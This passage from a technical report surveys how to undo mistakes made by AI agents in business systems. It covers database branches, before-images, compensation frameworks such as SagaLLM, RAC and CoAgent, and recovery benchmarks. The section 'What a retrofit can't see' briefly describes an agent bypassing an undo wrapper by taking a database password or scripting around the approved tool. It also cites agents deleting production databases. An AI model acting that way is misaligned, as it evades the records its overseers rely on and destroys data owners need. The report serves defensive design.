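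The five primitives remain a proposal. The paper's experiments are on parallel coding agents, and show how they can fail when an orchestrator doesn't track which data each agent depends on. In one task, agents removed an outdated setting from a large web framework. Running the subtasks in parallel, in the planned order, took about 40% less time than running them one by one, but broke the code. After the planner saw the failure and added the missing dependencies, the agents succeeded and were still 1.23 times as fast as the one-by-one run. This is good evidence for tracking conflicts, but it doesn't show how a payment service would perform with tentative writes.

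### Working on a branch of the database

A database branch is a writable version of the database that shares unchanged data with the original instead of copying it. The wholesaler could give its agent a branch at 10:00 and keep its staff on the main version. The limit of 50,000 would exist only on the branch, so customer 117 couldn't order against it. At 10:30 someone could delete the branch without losing the colleague's new address, which she had entered in the main version.

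An open SQL transaction can hide changes in a similar way, but it is better suited to short jobs. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) reports that a long transaction forces the database to keep old versions of its data for longer. An agent also can't leave a transaction and return to it later by name, and transactions provide no way to merge one of several alternatives. In the paper's tests, ordinary transactions could handle only two of five types of agent work, both of which discarded each attempt right after evaluating it.

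Some evidence suggests that agents use branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at Neon, a company that hosts branchable databases, created 20 times more branches than humans and performed 50 times more rollbacks. The paper doesn't give the period, the number of users or the way of counting. The figures also don't show that agents make 50 times more mistakes, because the paper describes agents that deliberately try many possible updates and keep one, so a rollback is often a normal part of the search.

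BranchBench tested how well current databases handle this kind of search. The two most capable systems, Neon and Dolt, have opposite weaknesses. Neon starts a separate computing instance for each branch, which keeps queries fast but makes creating a branch about 25 times slower than in Dolt and switching branches about 1,500 times slower. Dolt stores all branches in one shared tree and can create a new branch almost instantly, but it has to search more of the tree as branches and changes accumulate. Its reads became up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's, with the worst cases occurring in queries over a range of records in a simulation with very many branches.

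Part of the gap comes from the set-up, since the researchers ran Dolt on their own server but reached Neon over a network, which added delay. Dolt was faster at looking up single records. The set-up explains the limits on scale less easily. No system finished all five workloads within two hours. Neon's service allowed only 20 live branches at once, and it completed 25 of 100 steps in the software development workload. Dolt finished that workload but completed only 170 of 1,000 steps in a search that explores deep chains of decisions.

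The wholesaler needs far less than this, because one agent cleaning customer records needs only one branch, which either system could easily provide. The difficulty comes when the agent's work is mostly right and someone wants to keep it. By 10:30 the main version has the address the colleague corrected and the branch doesn't, so replacing the main version with the branch would lose her correction. Dolt can compare both versions with their common starting point and merge them. Neon has no merge operation, so the wholesaler would have to reapply the agent's approved changes to the main version. BranchBench assumed that nobody else was using the database, so its results don't show how well merging works while staff are working on the same records.

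A branch also covers only the database. An agent that emails customers from a branch sends real emails, so the wholesaler would still need something like Atomix's gate or Cordon's outbox for the price offer.

### Before and after the commit

How well a transactional interface protects the wholesaler depends on when the wholesaler finds the mistake. The comparison below assumes that the transactional backend is otherwise an ordinary CRUD system.

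| Mistake | Transactional, found before commit | Transactional, found after commit | Event-sourced, found at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit raised to 50,000 | Abort leaves or restores 5,000 | Old limit gone unless someone saved it | Log still contains 5,000 |
| Customer 204 deleted | Abort keeps or restores the record | Record gone unless someone saved it | Staff can rebuild the record |
| Price offer emailed | Never sent | Sent | Sent |

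An ordinary backend does not need the old values after the commit. Cordon, for example, copies the shadow state over the real files at that point. Someone could keep the saved values and compensating steps for longer, but that is a retrofitted undo log, and the transaction itself no longer helps to undo the change. An event-sourced backend still has the old limit a year later.

An event log has no waiting period, so once the backend has appended "credit limit set to 50,000", every program that reads the log can act on it. A log also doesn't make changes to separate streams succeed or fail together, so an agent that crashes halfway through updating 900 customers leaves 450 changed. A transaction that covered all 900 could abort and leave none of them changed.

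A backend can offer both by holding the agent's proposed events and adding them to the log only after someone approves them. The wholesaler could then set different waiting times for different actions. An email to a customer might wait an hour for a person to read it, because it can't be recalled once sent. An address change could commit within seconds, since the log would still let someone correct an error whenever they noticed it.

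## How is undo added to existing databases and SaaS APIs?

Retrofits for existing software differ in how much of the past they can reconstruct. The table applies each kind of retrofit to the wholesaler's three mistakes.

| Retrofit | Limit of 50,000 | Deleted customer 204 | Price offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of requests | The new limit only | The number 204 only | The text sent |
| Before-images | The old limit | The record, plus any links saved with it | Nothing to restore |
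| Change capture or versioned tables | The old limit | Rows from every table covered | Nothing to restore |
| Calls paired with inverses | A call that resets the limit | A call that recreates the customer | Usually no inverse |
| Drafts and trash | No help | The original record, for a time | An unsent draft |
| Snapshots | The limit at the last snapshot | Everything in the copied system | Nothing to restore |

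### From a request log to before-images

If the wholesaler had logged only the agent's requests, it would know at 10:30 which records to correct but not which values to restore. Replaying requests would recover the old limit and customer 204's details only if the log included every writer's requests since the database was created, so a log that begins with the agent's first call wouldn't be enough.

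A before-image needs one extra read. A wrapper, a small program between the agent and the database, handles the change to customer 117 in four steps:

1. It reads the current record and saves a copy elsewhere.
2. It confirms that the copy exists.
3. It runs the agent's update.
4. It saves the resulting record, the after-image, together with the agent's run ID.

Waghmare and Sufi call an action restorable only if the second step succeeds. If the copy fails, their rules classify the action as if no backup had been set up, and the agent may then need a person's approval.

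A manager might change the limit from 5,000 to 8,000 after the wrapper reads it but before the agent writes, leaving the wrapper with an outdated saved value. In its own database, the wholesaler can prevent this by locking the record and doing the read and write in one transaction. Through a SaaS API, it can prevent this only if the vendor supports conditional writes.

The wrapper should also log each call before sending it. Otherwise, if the connection drops after the change takes effect but before the reply arrives, the log has no record of the change. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovery by tool-using agents, makes all 12 of its held-out workflows fail at this point. In one, an agent renews a customer's service contract through an API that cannot detect repeated requests.

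With the before-image saved, the wholesaler can reset customer 117. The obvious method is to write the saved record back:

`UPDATE customers SET credit_limit = 5000, address = '12 Mill Lane' WHERE id = 117;`

Like any whole-record restore, that erases the colleague's address correction. Restoring the one field that the agent changed avoids the problem:

`UPDATE customers SET credit_limit = 5000 WHERE id = 117 AND credit_limit = 50000;`

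The last condition makes this a conditional write. If the limit is no longer 50,000, the statement changes nothing, and the wrapper can refer the case to a person. The undo would still overwrite the decision of a manager who reviewed the account at 10:20 and decided that 50,000 was right, because the value is the same as the one the agent set.

A general undo program doesn't know in advance which field matters. It can work this out by comparing three versions of the record:

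| Field | Before the agent | After the agent | At 10:30 | Undo writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 5,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Address | 12 Mill Lane | 12 Mill Lane | 21 Mill Lane | Nothing |

If the agent changed a field and nobody has changed it since, the program restores the old value. If the agent didn't change the field, the program leaves it alone. If both the agent and someone else changed it, a person has to decide. The wrapper saves the after-image too because comparing only the original record with the current one would show which fields differ, but not who changed them.

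### Bringing back a deleted record

The before-image of customer 204 contains the complete row, but other rows refer to that row. Depending on how the database handles those links, deleting a customer may also delete its orders and contacts, leave them attached to no customer, or fail. A wrapper that saved only the customer's row would restore the customer without its linked orders and contacts.

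The wholesaler can usually reinsert the row in its own database under the number 204, but a vendor's API often won't allow that. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes creating an entry under a server-assigned identifier as a standard kind of API write. The recreated customer might therefore get the number 918, and the wholesaler would have to find every order, invoice and contact that pointed to 204 and attach it to 918. The old number may also be in its accounting software, which the wrapper has never interacted with.

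Retrying a create request is also risky, because two identical requests produce two records. If the undo times out and tries again, the wholesaler could end up with two copies of a customer record that the agent mistook for a duplicate and deleted.

An agent can do damage just by breaking a link between records. Virtualization Review's *Rubrik Hits Undo on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025) repeats an example from Rubrik in which an agent that prepares quotes breaks the link between a deal and a customer account. A check for missing records would not detect this, because both records still exist.

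### Histories kept by the database

Some databases can save old values themselves, which covers changes by every program that writes to them, not just the agent. Change data capture is one way to do this, but its usefulness depends on a setting that's easy to miss. By default, PostgreSQL's change stream includes the new version of an updated row but only the key of a deleted row. The wholesaler would find 50,000 and the number 204 there, which is hardly better than the request log, unless it had kept the stream since staff first entered the data. An administrator can configure PostgreSQL to include complete old rows, but has to do so before the mistake.

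System-versioned tables are easier to use for undo. The SQL standard has included them since 2011, and Microsoft's SQL Server and MariaDB both support them. Whenever a program updates or deletes a row, the database moves the old version to a history table with the times between which it was current. With versioning on, the wholesaler could look up the old limit directly (the date is invented):

`SELECT credit_limit FROM customers FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF '2026-10-05 09:59' WHERE id = 117;`

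This is the retrofit closest to an event log. The history contains both the agent's change and the colleague's correction, and existing applications can usually keep working as before. But like change data capture, it doesn't record why a change was made, and it identifies the agent only if the table has a column for that.

The history is also usually stored in the same database as the data, so an agent that deletes the database, as one did at PocketOS, deletes the history too. An administrator's account can turn versioning off. The wholesaler can't use any of these methods for records in a vendor's application, because the vendor decides what the database keeps.

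### Pairing each call with an inverse

Restoring the saved value for customer 117 takes one line of SQL. Undoing forty calls that an agent made to six services requires knowing which call reverses each one, what inputs the reversing calls need and what order to run them in. Several recent systems automate this work.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt the saga design to groups of agents. If step j fails, the system runs the compensating steps C for the steps already completed, latest first:

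`C_(j-1), ..., C_2, C_1`

In SagaLLM's travel example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a train. If the train booking fails, SagaLLM can cancel the hotel and then the flight, with any fees that apply. It saves the confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines it needs to do this. It also keeps a graph of which steps depend on which, to work out what a failure affects.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) argues that SagaLLM leaves too much to a language model. The model writes the plan's code, chooses the compensating operations and finds their inputs, and it can make mistakes in all three. SagaLLM also builds a new workflow from a written task, so it can't protect an agent that a company already runs.

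RAC instead attaches to an existing agent. It intercepts each tool call, logs it as pending, and records the result. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary and otherwise looks for another tool that can do the same task. If neither works, an ordinary program rebuilds the order of events from the log and compensates for the completed calls, starting with those that depend on others.

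RAC looks for the compensation for "book flight" in the developer's settings and in the tool's Model Context Protocol description, where Perera and colleagues add a label that names the reversing tool. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model. RAC then has to fill in the reversing tool's inputs, such as the confirmation reference that the booking returned. Recovery can therefore still depend on the model, and most of the paper's experiments relied on it to match tools with their compensations.

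The wholesaler's case shows how this approach can fail. Reversing "set credit limit" means calling the same tool with the old limit, 5,000. RAC looks for that value in its log of requests and replies, but it will be there only if the agent happened to read the record first or the API returned the old value. The log doesn't include before-images, which are copies of records saved before each change, unless someone adds them.

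*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also saves the state. Its agents repair faults in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud software. Before a change, STRATUS puts the affected resource's current state on a stack, and an undo restores the saved states, latest first. Kubernetes suits this method because an operator describes the state the software should be in and the platform works towards it, so resubmitting the old description is often enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that application data and interactions with outside systems may need more elaborate compensation.

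STRATUS also has a numerical rule for when to undo. It scores the severity of a fault as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines:

`severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × violations + w3 × unhealthy machines`

The agent may temporarily make things worse, as long as the score is no higher at the end of a batch than at the start. In one illustration, a repair with a bad software image raises the score from 15 to 24 and then 30, and STRATUS returns the system to a score of 15. The guarantee assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time. A lock enforces this among STRATUS's own agents, but it would not stop a colleague from editing the same resource through another tool.

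### Tools that carry their own undo

CoAgent is designed for several agents working on the same systems at once, and it builds the undo into each tool. A tool that changes anything has three parts:

1. `prepare` runs just before the change and saves everything the undo will need.
2. `exec` makes the change.
3. `reverse` is a script that restores the earlier state, and the framework can run it without consulting the agent.

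Before a command deletes a database, `prepare` copies the database's structure and all its rows. In the wholesaler example, it would copy customer 117's limit to a temporary folder. Lyu and colleagues insist on writing `reverse` in advance because the change may destroy the information `reverse` needs.

CoAgent uses these scripts to keep agents' work in a fixed order. If agent B ranks after agent A but has already changed a record when A's change arrives, CoAgent may reverse B's change, apply A's and then reapply B's. If B had only read the record, CoAgent notifies B, which then decides whether its plan still holds. This protects later writes better than a simple rollback does, but CoAgent, like Atomix, would miss the colleague's correction.

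In Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent, another agent, called the ToolSmith, can write these tools. It may read the target system but not change it. When a working agent needs an operation that isn't in the library, it sends the ToolSmith a description or the command it wants to run. The ToolSmith identifies what the command reads and changes, adds `prepare` and `reverse`, and returns a finished tool. In an experiment on Kubernetes repair tasks, the library started empty and held 25 tools after 71 tasks. Twelve of the tools made changes, and each had a `reverse` script that could run.

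An undo script may run without errors and still restore too little. If the ToolSmith writes a tool for deleting customers and overlooks that the database deletes their contacts too, `prepare` won't save the contacts, because the same misunderstanding would affect both the change and its undo.

### When the undo starts, and what happens without one

None of these systems is built for someone who notices a mistake half an hour later.

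| System | What starts an undo | What it undoes |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A failed step or a failed validation | Steps that the failure affects |
| RAC | An error, a timeout or a failed check that the user defined | Every completed call in the log |
| STRATUS | A crash or a worse severity score | The current batch, at most 20 commands |
| CoAgent | Changes that land in the wrong order | The misplaced changes, before reapplying them |

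Each system starts an undo in response to something software can detect while the agents are still working, but the wholesaler's mistakes came to light only when a person looked. The same logs and scripts could be useful at 10:30 if the system kept them and let a person start the undo. CoAgent, however, clears the temporary folder when the agent's session commits, because the saved values are no longer used after that. Keeping the folders for a month would be a small change to the design, but someone would have to protect a growing store of old customer data.

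The systems differ most in how they handle actions that have no inverse, such as the price offer. RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. Perera and colleagues explain that a stricter rule would block harmless operations, such as printing a line of text, which can't be undone but does no damage. RAC would therefore put an email to a customer in the same class as a line on a screen. Perera and colleagues suggest asking the user or a language model as future work.

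STRATUS instead refuses any action that has no undo. CoAgent has an "unrecoverable" tag for tools that send external mail or make payments, and it holds calls to these tools until every agent earlier in the order has committed. This prevents an agent from sending an email based on data that another agent is about to change. Holding the call would not have stopped the price offer, since no other agent was involved and nobody checks the content.

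Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, put the check before the call. A person writes a table of each tool's inverses and compensations, with a score between 0 and 1 for how fully each one restores the earlier state. When an agent proposes a change, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step:

`score(sequence) = min(score of each step)`

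POLAR scores an action with an external side effect at 0 and takes points off a compensation that has a cancellation fee. The tested version refuses anything that scores below 0.80, so it would stop the price offer and probably many emails that the wholesaler wanted to send. A high score is reliable only if the table is right, and Kang and colleagues describe the sequence POLAR finds as "not proof that recovery will succeed".

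### Drafts, trash and what SaaS products keep

A wrapper can also replace an action with one that is easier to undo. In miclchen's proposal, an email becomes a draft. STRATUS moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. For customer 204, the wrapper could mark the record as inactive or move it to the application's trash. This is better than recreating the customer later because the original record can keep its number and links.

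The wrapper here depends on what the vendor offers. The table lists limits that three large vendors documented in 2025. Vendors change these limits, so a company that relies on one should check the current documentation.

| Product and data | What it keeps | For how long | Can a program restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, deleted records | The record, in a recycle bin | 15 days | Yes, through the SOAP API |
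| Salesforce, field history | Old and new values of up to 20 chosen fields per type of record | 18 months, or 24 through the API | Only by writing the old value again |
| Google Drive, trashed files | The file | 30 days | Yes |
| Google Drive, replaced versions of uploaded files | The earlier version | 30 days, unless marked to keep | By downloading it and uploading it again |
| Stripe, deleted customers | No restorable copy | Not applicable | No |

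If the wholesaler kept its customers in Salesforce, it could restore customer 204 with the same identifier for about two weeks. It could look up customer 117's old limit only if an administrator had turned on history for that field before 10:00. Even with history on, Salesforce records only who changed a long text field and when, not the text itself, so the wholesaler couldn't use it to recover a page of customer notes that an agent had rewritten.

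Google Drive has a problem similar to Railway's. When a person deletes a file on the website, it goes to the trash. The API can also move files to the trash, but its delete operation removes them permanently. A wrapper can block that operation and let the agent only move files to the trash. Stripe has no milder form of delete. Deleting a customer also cancels their subscriptions immediately, so a wrapper would have to hold the request for a person to review.

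Google Workspace keeps its audit log of Drive activity for six months, far longer than it keeps deleted files in the trash, but the log doesn't contain the files' earlier contents. Four months after an agent deleted a contract, an administrator could prove the deletion but couldn't recover the contract.

### Snapshots and rewind products

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Taking one requires no knowledge of individual tools, and the copy includes related records that a hand-written before-image might miss. But restoring a snapshot undoes everyone's later changes along with the agent's. If the wholesaler restored its whole database to 9:59, it would lose the colleague's correction and every order that had arrived since.

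Rubrik says its Agent Rewind product, announced in August 2025, can undo an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code without a full restore. The product records the agent's prompts, plans and tool calls, links them to the data that changed, and retrieves the old data from immutable snapshots. It has since become part of a larger package for managing agents, according to Techzine's *Rubrik launches Agent Cloud for secure deployment of AI agents*.

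These are a vendor's claims. In one of Rubrik's examples, an agent deletes a production database, and the product restores it without undoing valid changes "made elsewhere in the environment". Those changes are comparatively easy to preserve. The claims don't cover the hardest case, in which the wholesaler needs to keep a change to the same record the agent changed. That requires the field-by-field comparison described above or something equivalent. A buyer could test for it in an afternoon by letting an agent change one field, changing another field of the same record by hand, and asking for a rewind.

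The timing of the snapshot also matters. A nightly copy would have customer 117's old limit but not a limit that a manager set at 9:30. NAND Research's *Rubrik Agent Rewind* reports that the product takes snapshots before agent actions, which would avoid this problem. It also reports that agents must be "observable and cooperative", meaning that they expose their actions to the product.

### What a retrofit can't see

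Every retrofit that intercepts calls depends on the agent using the intercepted path. The retrofit saves no before-image if the agent finds a database password and connects directly, or writes a short script to do in one step what the approved tool does one record at a time. The wholesaler can reduce this risk by giving the database password only to the wrapper. A history kept inside the database also records direct changes, as long as the password doesn't allow someone to turn the history off.

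Automation inside the application is harder to control. Suppose the vendor's software reacts to a higher credit limit by notifying a sales manager and copying the new limit to the accounting system. The wrapper has logged one call, but that call had three effects. CoAgent requires every tool to declare what it reads and changes, because a call can affect more than its inputs suggest, but the declaration covers only the effects its author knew about. The undo can also trigger the same automation again. Resetting customer 117's limit to 5,000 might send the customer a notice of a credit cut, even though it was never told about the increase.

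A wrapper also can't reverse changes made before it was installed, because each before-image captures only what the record contains at that moment. If the wholesaler adds a wrapper on Monday, the wrapper can reverse the agent's changes from then on, but not those from the previous Friday. It also can't detect whether a value it saved on Monday was one of Friday's mistakes, so an undo could restore the mistake.

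## How well does retrofitted undo work when tested?

Few tests of agents include an undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the field. Two popular benchmarks, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an agent's action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and reverse a wrong one. The tests that do include an undo each cover part of the wholesaler's problem. The largest of these tests involves an agent that can't tell whether its change went through.

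### Lost replies

*UndoBench* has 36 workflows from eight kinds of business software, including payments, customer records, messaging and databases. The researchers kept 12 for the final test. In each of these 12, the service makes the agent's change, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent has to finish the task with every change made exactly once. It fails if it charges a customer twice or stops with a step missing.

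In the benchmark's main test, the agent's change is correct and should stay, so the test doesn't involve undoing a mistake, despite the benchmark's name. The researchers left out checkpoints because they couldn't take a snapshot of a remote payment service, and compensating actions because the test's rules gave agents no inverse operations.

To separate skill at the task from skill at recovery, the researchers ran every task in pairs. The control run had no fault, and the other run had the same settings and random seed but lost the reply. Control runs passed in 2,406 of 2,880 pairs, or 83.54%. The two recovery rates are:

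`all pairs: 1,124 recovered / 2,880 = 39.03%`

`pairs with a passing control: 1,124 recovered / 2,406 = 46.72%`

The 46.72% figure is the better measure of recovery, because an agent that can't do a task normally can't show whether it would recover. Both percentages are based on the same number of recoveries, because no agent recovered in a pair whose control run had failed.

The 2,880 pairs (5,760 runs) come from 12 workflows, two models, two agent frameworks, three recovery methods and 20 random seeds. Both models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, are small and date from 2024. The choice of framework made almost no difference. The results for each recovery method follow.

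| Method | Recovered, where the control passed | Pairs with a duplicate change |
|---|---|---|
| Retry up to three times | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Keep a local journal of calls | 43.89% | 51.67% |

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. It works only if the service checks it, and only three of the 12 did. The journal helped even less. It showed that the agent had sent a request, but not whether the service had acted on it, so the agent usually tried again.

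These averages combine sharply different results across workflows. In five of them, plain retrying produced a duplicate every time, 400 times in all. In three others it always worked, for example because Git doesn't allow the same release tag to be created twice. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which services the researchers picked. With only 12 workflows, the 95% confidence interval for the key's 10.7-point advantage runs from 0 to 24 points. One storage workflow also failed in all 240 control runs, so its results can't be used to measure recovery.

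Newer models didn't solve the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 passed 79% of control runs but recovered in only 21% of eligible pairs with plain retrying, and in 33% with keys. Changing all 12 services to recognise repeated requests raised recovery to 97%, with no duplicates. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened before the model had called any tool. These results are strong evidence that the service itself has to change, which a company can't do by wrapping a vendor's API.

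The timing of the fault also mattered. When the connection failed before the service had changed anything, plain retrying recovered in 78% of eligible pairs. When a service stopped halfway through a change, all three methods failed every time on the four workflows where this could be tested. Checking the service's state before retrying led to recovery only in the cloud deployment workflow. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked further work. In a storage workflow, the agent couldn't see its half-finished upload in the service, and it uploaded the file again.

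In a small scripted test on two workflows, a program checked the remote state after a lost reply. In all 40 simulated cases, it confirmed that the change had gone through and avoided a second attempt, without running any inverse operation. The researchers caution that this result illustrates the value of being able to check, but doesn't estimate how a model would perform across the benchmark.

Retries can also make a later undo restore the wrong value. Suppose the wholesaler's wrapper reads customer 117's record before every attempt. If the first attempt succeeds but the reply gets lost, the wrapper reads the record again and saves the new limit, 50,000, as the old one. The wrapper has to keep the before-image from the first attempt.

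### Two measures of a successful undo

Waghmare and Sufi ran a small test of reversal itself. An agent edited a text file, and sometimes someone else edited it afterwards. The researchers then tried to remove the agent's edit in one of three ways: restoring the whole file, restoring it only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, or running a three-way merge, which works like the field-by-field comparison for customer 117. Each result in the table held for all four versions of the file, which differed in character set and line endings.

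| Later edit | Restore whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Removes agent's edit | Removes agent's edit | Removes agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Erases later edit | Leaves file alone | Removes agent's edit, keeps later one |
| On the same line | Erases later edit | Leaves file alone | Leaves file alone |

These cases account for 36 of the 48 observations. In the other 12, no backup was available, so the test program withheld the agent's edit, leaving nothing to undo.

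The second experiment used tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database. It covered 16 scenarios, each with two versions of the text, for 32 observations in all. The two versions gave the same result in every scenario. Five scenarios show why undo needs more than one measure of success.

| What happened | Undo | Back to the starting state? | Later work kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent created a table, then someone added a row | Drop the table | Yes | No |
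| Agent changed one row, then someone changed another | Restore the agent's row if unchanged | No | Yes |
| Agent changed a row, then someone changed the same row | Restore the row if unchanged | No | Yes |
| Agent made a Git commit, then someone made another | Go back one commit | No | No |
| Agent made a commit while a merge was pending | Go back one commit, keeping the files | No | No later work |

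Dropping the table returned the database to exactly its starting state but destroyed another person's row. Restoring a single row removed the agent's change and kept the other person's, which was the best possible result, but it failed the test of matching the starting state. Once anyone else has changed the data, returning it exactly to its starting state removes their work. The record the wholesaler wants for customer 117 would fail the same test.

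Keeping later work doesn't prove that an undo worked, either. When both writers had changed the same row, the conditional restore kept the later value by doing nothing. A useful test has to check separately whether the mistake is gone and whether everyone else's work is still there.

The two Git cases failed for different reasons. In one case, another person had committed after the agent, so going back one commit removed that person's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The person's file stayed on disk. A check on the latest commit would have stopped this. In the pending-merge case, the undo restored the branch, the files and the list of changes ready to commit, but not Git's markers that a merge was in progress. Git would therefore treat the next commit as an ordinary one. Waghmare and Sufi's own list of tools had labelled this kind of commit restorable.

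In a third set of tests, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. When the page itself saved each change locally, reopening the tab recovered the whole draft in all three.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results show that an undo can fail in these ways but not how often it would. The later writer had always finished before the undo began, so simultaneous edits remain untested.

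In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of removing one change while keeping a later one. The changes were ones that agents made to their own prompts, tools and settings, not to business data. Restoring before-images (copies of only the parts that the unwanted change touched, saved before that change) worked in all 300 tasks where the later change was to a different part, and in 159 of 300 where both changes were to the same part. Recovery programs written by a language model worked in 243 and 131 of those tasks, respectively. They never succeeded where before-images failed, so simple before-images are hard to improve on for data that a program can copy and write back.

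### Choosing the inverse automatically

Before-images are less useful when the undo is a separate operation, such as cancelling a booking. Perera and colleagues tested Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. RAC mostly relied on a language model to find the undo operation. It succeeded in 97%, 100% and 99% of runs in the three areas, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for an ordinary agent. SagaLLM succeeded in 97%, 98% and 100%.

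In these tests, an agent succeeds if it completes the task or if it passes the customer to a person without leaving unwanted changes behind. In the phone company tasks, SagaLLM had a 100% success rate but completed only 2% of tasks, while RAC completed 99%. RAC used 176,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, compared with SagaLLM's 100,000.

A second benchmark, REALM-Bench, has planning problems such as scheduling and disaster relief. On five of its problems, with three runs each, nearly every method succeeded. The clearest difference was in token use, with SagaLLM using between 52,000 and 250,000 tokens and RAC between 9,000 and 33,000. The paper's tables are inconsistent on one problem, where one table lists RAC as succeeding in all three runs and another lists it as succeeding in only one.

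Perera and colleagues then added three problems that included failures the instructions didn't mention. The table gives the number of successes in three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Added problem | Ordinary agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Third of three bookings always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

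RAC did best overall, but most of these successes involved no undo. An agent can solve the temporary failures by retrying, and RAC handled the permanent ones without compensating actions. Only the booking problem required the agent to reverse completed work, by cancelling the first two bookings, and RAC managed this twice. When Perera and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method failed all three attempts, which they attributed to hallucination. Three runs are too few to show that a stronger model makes recovery worse, but they give little reason to rely on one. The comparison with SagaLLM also needs some caution, because its published code didn't run and the researchers tested a version they had repaired.

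EvoUndo reports on a larger sample of undo operations written by a model. Of 478 changes that improved the agent, 197 came with an undo that failed verification. When the model had only a basic set of recovery operations, it repaired none of the 197 after general feedback on its failed attempts, and 38 after feedback that showed exactly what the undo had failed to restore. With a richer set of operations, which covered files and network connections, it repaired 180 from general feedback alone, so adding operations helped far more than improving the feedback.

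Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS, an agent that repairs cloud systems, on the AIOpsLab and ITBench problem sets with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. Its success rate at repairing faults was at least 1.5 times that of earlier repair agents. The researchers credit much of this improvement to undo, which lets the agent abandon a bad repair and try another. But the success rate measures how often STRATUS repaired faults, not how often undo restored the earlier state exactly, and the proof that STRATUS never leaves a system worse off assumes that every undo is exact. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, recommends rollback for agents and cites only STRATUS in support.

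### Which failures better records would fix

Some of these failures come from saving too little, and others would remain even with a complete history.

| Failure | Fuller before-image | Log of every writer |
|---|---|---|
| Undo loses Git's merge markers | Fixes it | Helps only if it covers Git's internal state |
| Undo erases someone's later work | Helps if taken again just before the undo | Keeps the lost work and shows whose it was |
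| Two writers changed the same value | Can't show who changed it or why | Shows the order, but a person may have to choose |
| Lost reply leads to a second charge | Doesn't fix it | Fixes it if the agent can look up its request |
| Service stops halfway and blocks repairs | Doesn't fix it | Doesn't fix it |
| Model picks the wrong inverse | Doesn't fix it | Doesn't fix it |

Saving a second before-image just before an undo helps because the undo can also go wrong. If someone had copied the database before dropping the agent's table, the copy would still contain the later row. When edits affect different rows or paragraphs, a conditional write or a merge avoids the damage without a full log.

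The case for logging every writer's changes is strongest when people and agents change the same value. Replaying the later changes without the agent's might solve some of the 141 same-part cases in EvoUndo that saved values didn't, but Sah and colleagues didn't test a log-based alternative. When a reply is lost, the service has to keep the log, because a record of the agent's own requests, like UndoBench's local journal, reveals little about whether the request took effect.

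In all 80 runs of one UndoBench workflow, plain retrying sent an on-call engineer a duplicate alert. Neither an event-sourced backend nor a retrofitted log can take back a message once it is sent.

None of these studies runs the same tasks on an event-sourced backend and a retrofitted one, so they can't show which would recover more of the wholesaler's data. A fair comparison would introduce the same mistakes into both systems, let a colleague edit some of the same records, and reveal the mistakes after a minute, an hour and a month. It would then count the mistakes removed, the later edits kept and the cases left for a person to decide.

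## How rare are event-sourced systems, and what does each approach cost?

No one appears to have counted event-sourced systems. Companies seldom publish how their internal software stores data, and the closest surveys cover only microservices, which are applications split into small services, often with a separate database for each. The available figures measure different things and range from 1.5% of one group of projects to about a quarter of one group of developers.

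### What the counts measure

The lowest figure, 1.49%, comes from *An Empirical Study on Database Usage in Microservices* (André, Raglianti and colleagues, 2025), which covered 1,005 established open-source projects on GitHub that looked like microservices. The researchers read each project's Docker Compose files, which list the programs, including databases, that an application starts. EventStoreDB, a database built for event sourcing, appeared in 15 projects, while relational databases appeared in 720 (71.64%).

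This count probably misses most event sourcing, because a developer can store events in an ordinary database. *An Empirical Characterization of Event Sourced Systems and Their Schema Evolution* lists the technology behind 19 event-sourced systems. One used EventStore, 16 used other databases, such as MySQL, MongoDB or Oracle, and the study names no database for the other two. The 1.49% is therefore better read as a minimum for these projects than as an estimate. If one in 17 were typical, the 15 projects on GitHub would imply a total of about 255, or a quarter of the sample, but a ratio that depends on a single system is too unreliable to support that figure.

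The highest figure comes from a survey, run around 2020, that asked 106 people with microservices experience how often they used each of 26 patterns when designing such systems. For event sourcing, 5.7% answered "very often", 20.8% "often", 28.3% "sometimes", 21.7% "rarely" and 23.6% "never". These answers don't measure the share of systems that use the pattern, since someone who works on ten systems and event-sources one could answer "sometimes". Some respondents may also have counted any program that sends messages called events as event-sourced. The sample didn't represent the whole industry, since 47 of the 106 were from Pakistan and 59% had no more than two years' experience with microservices.

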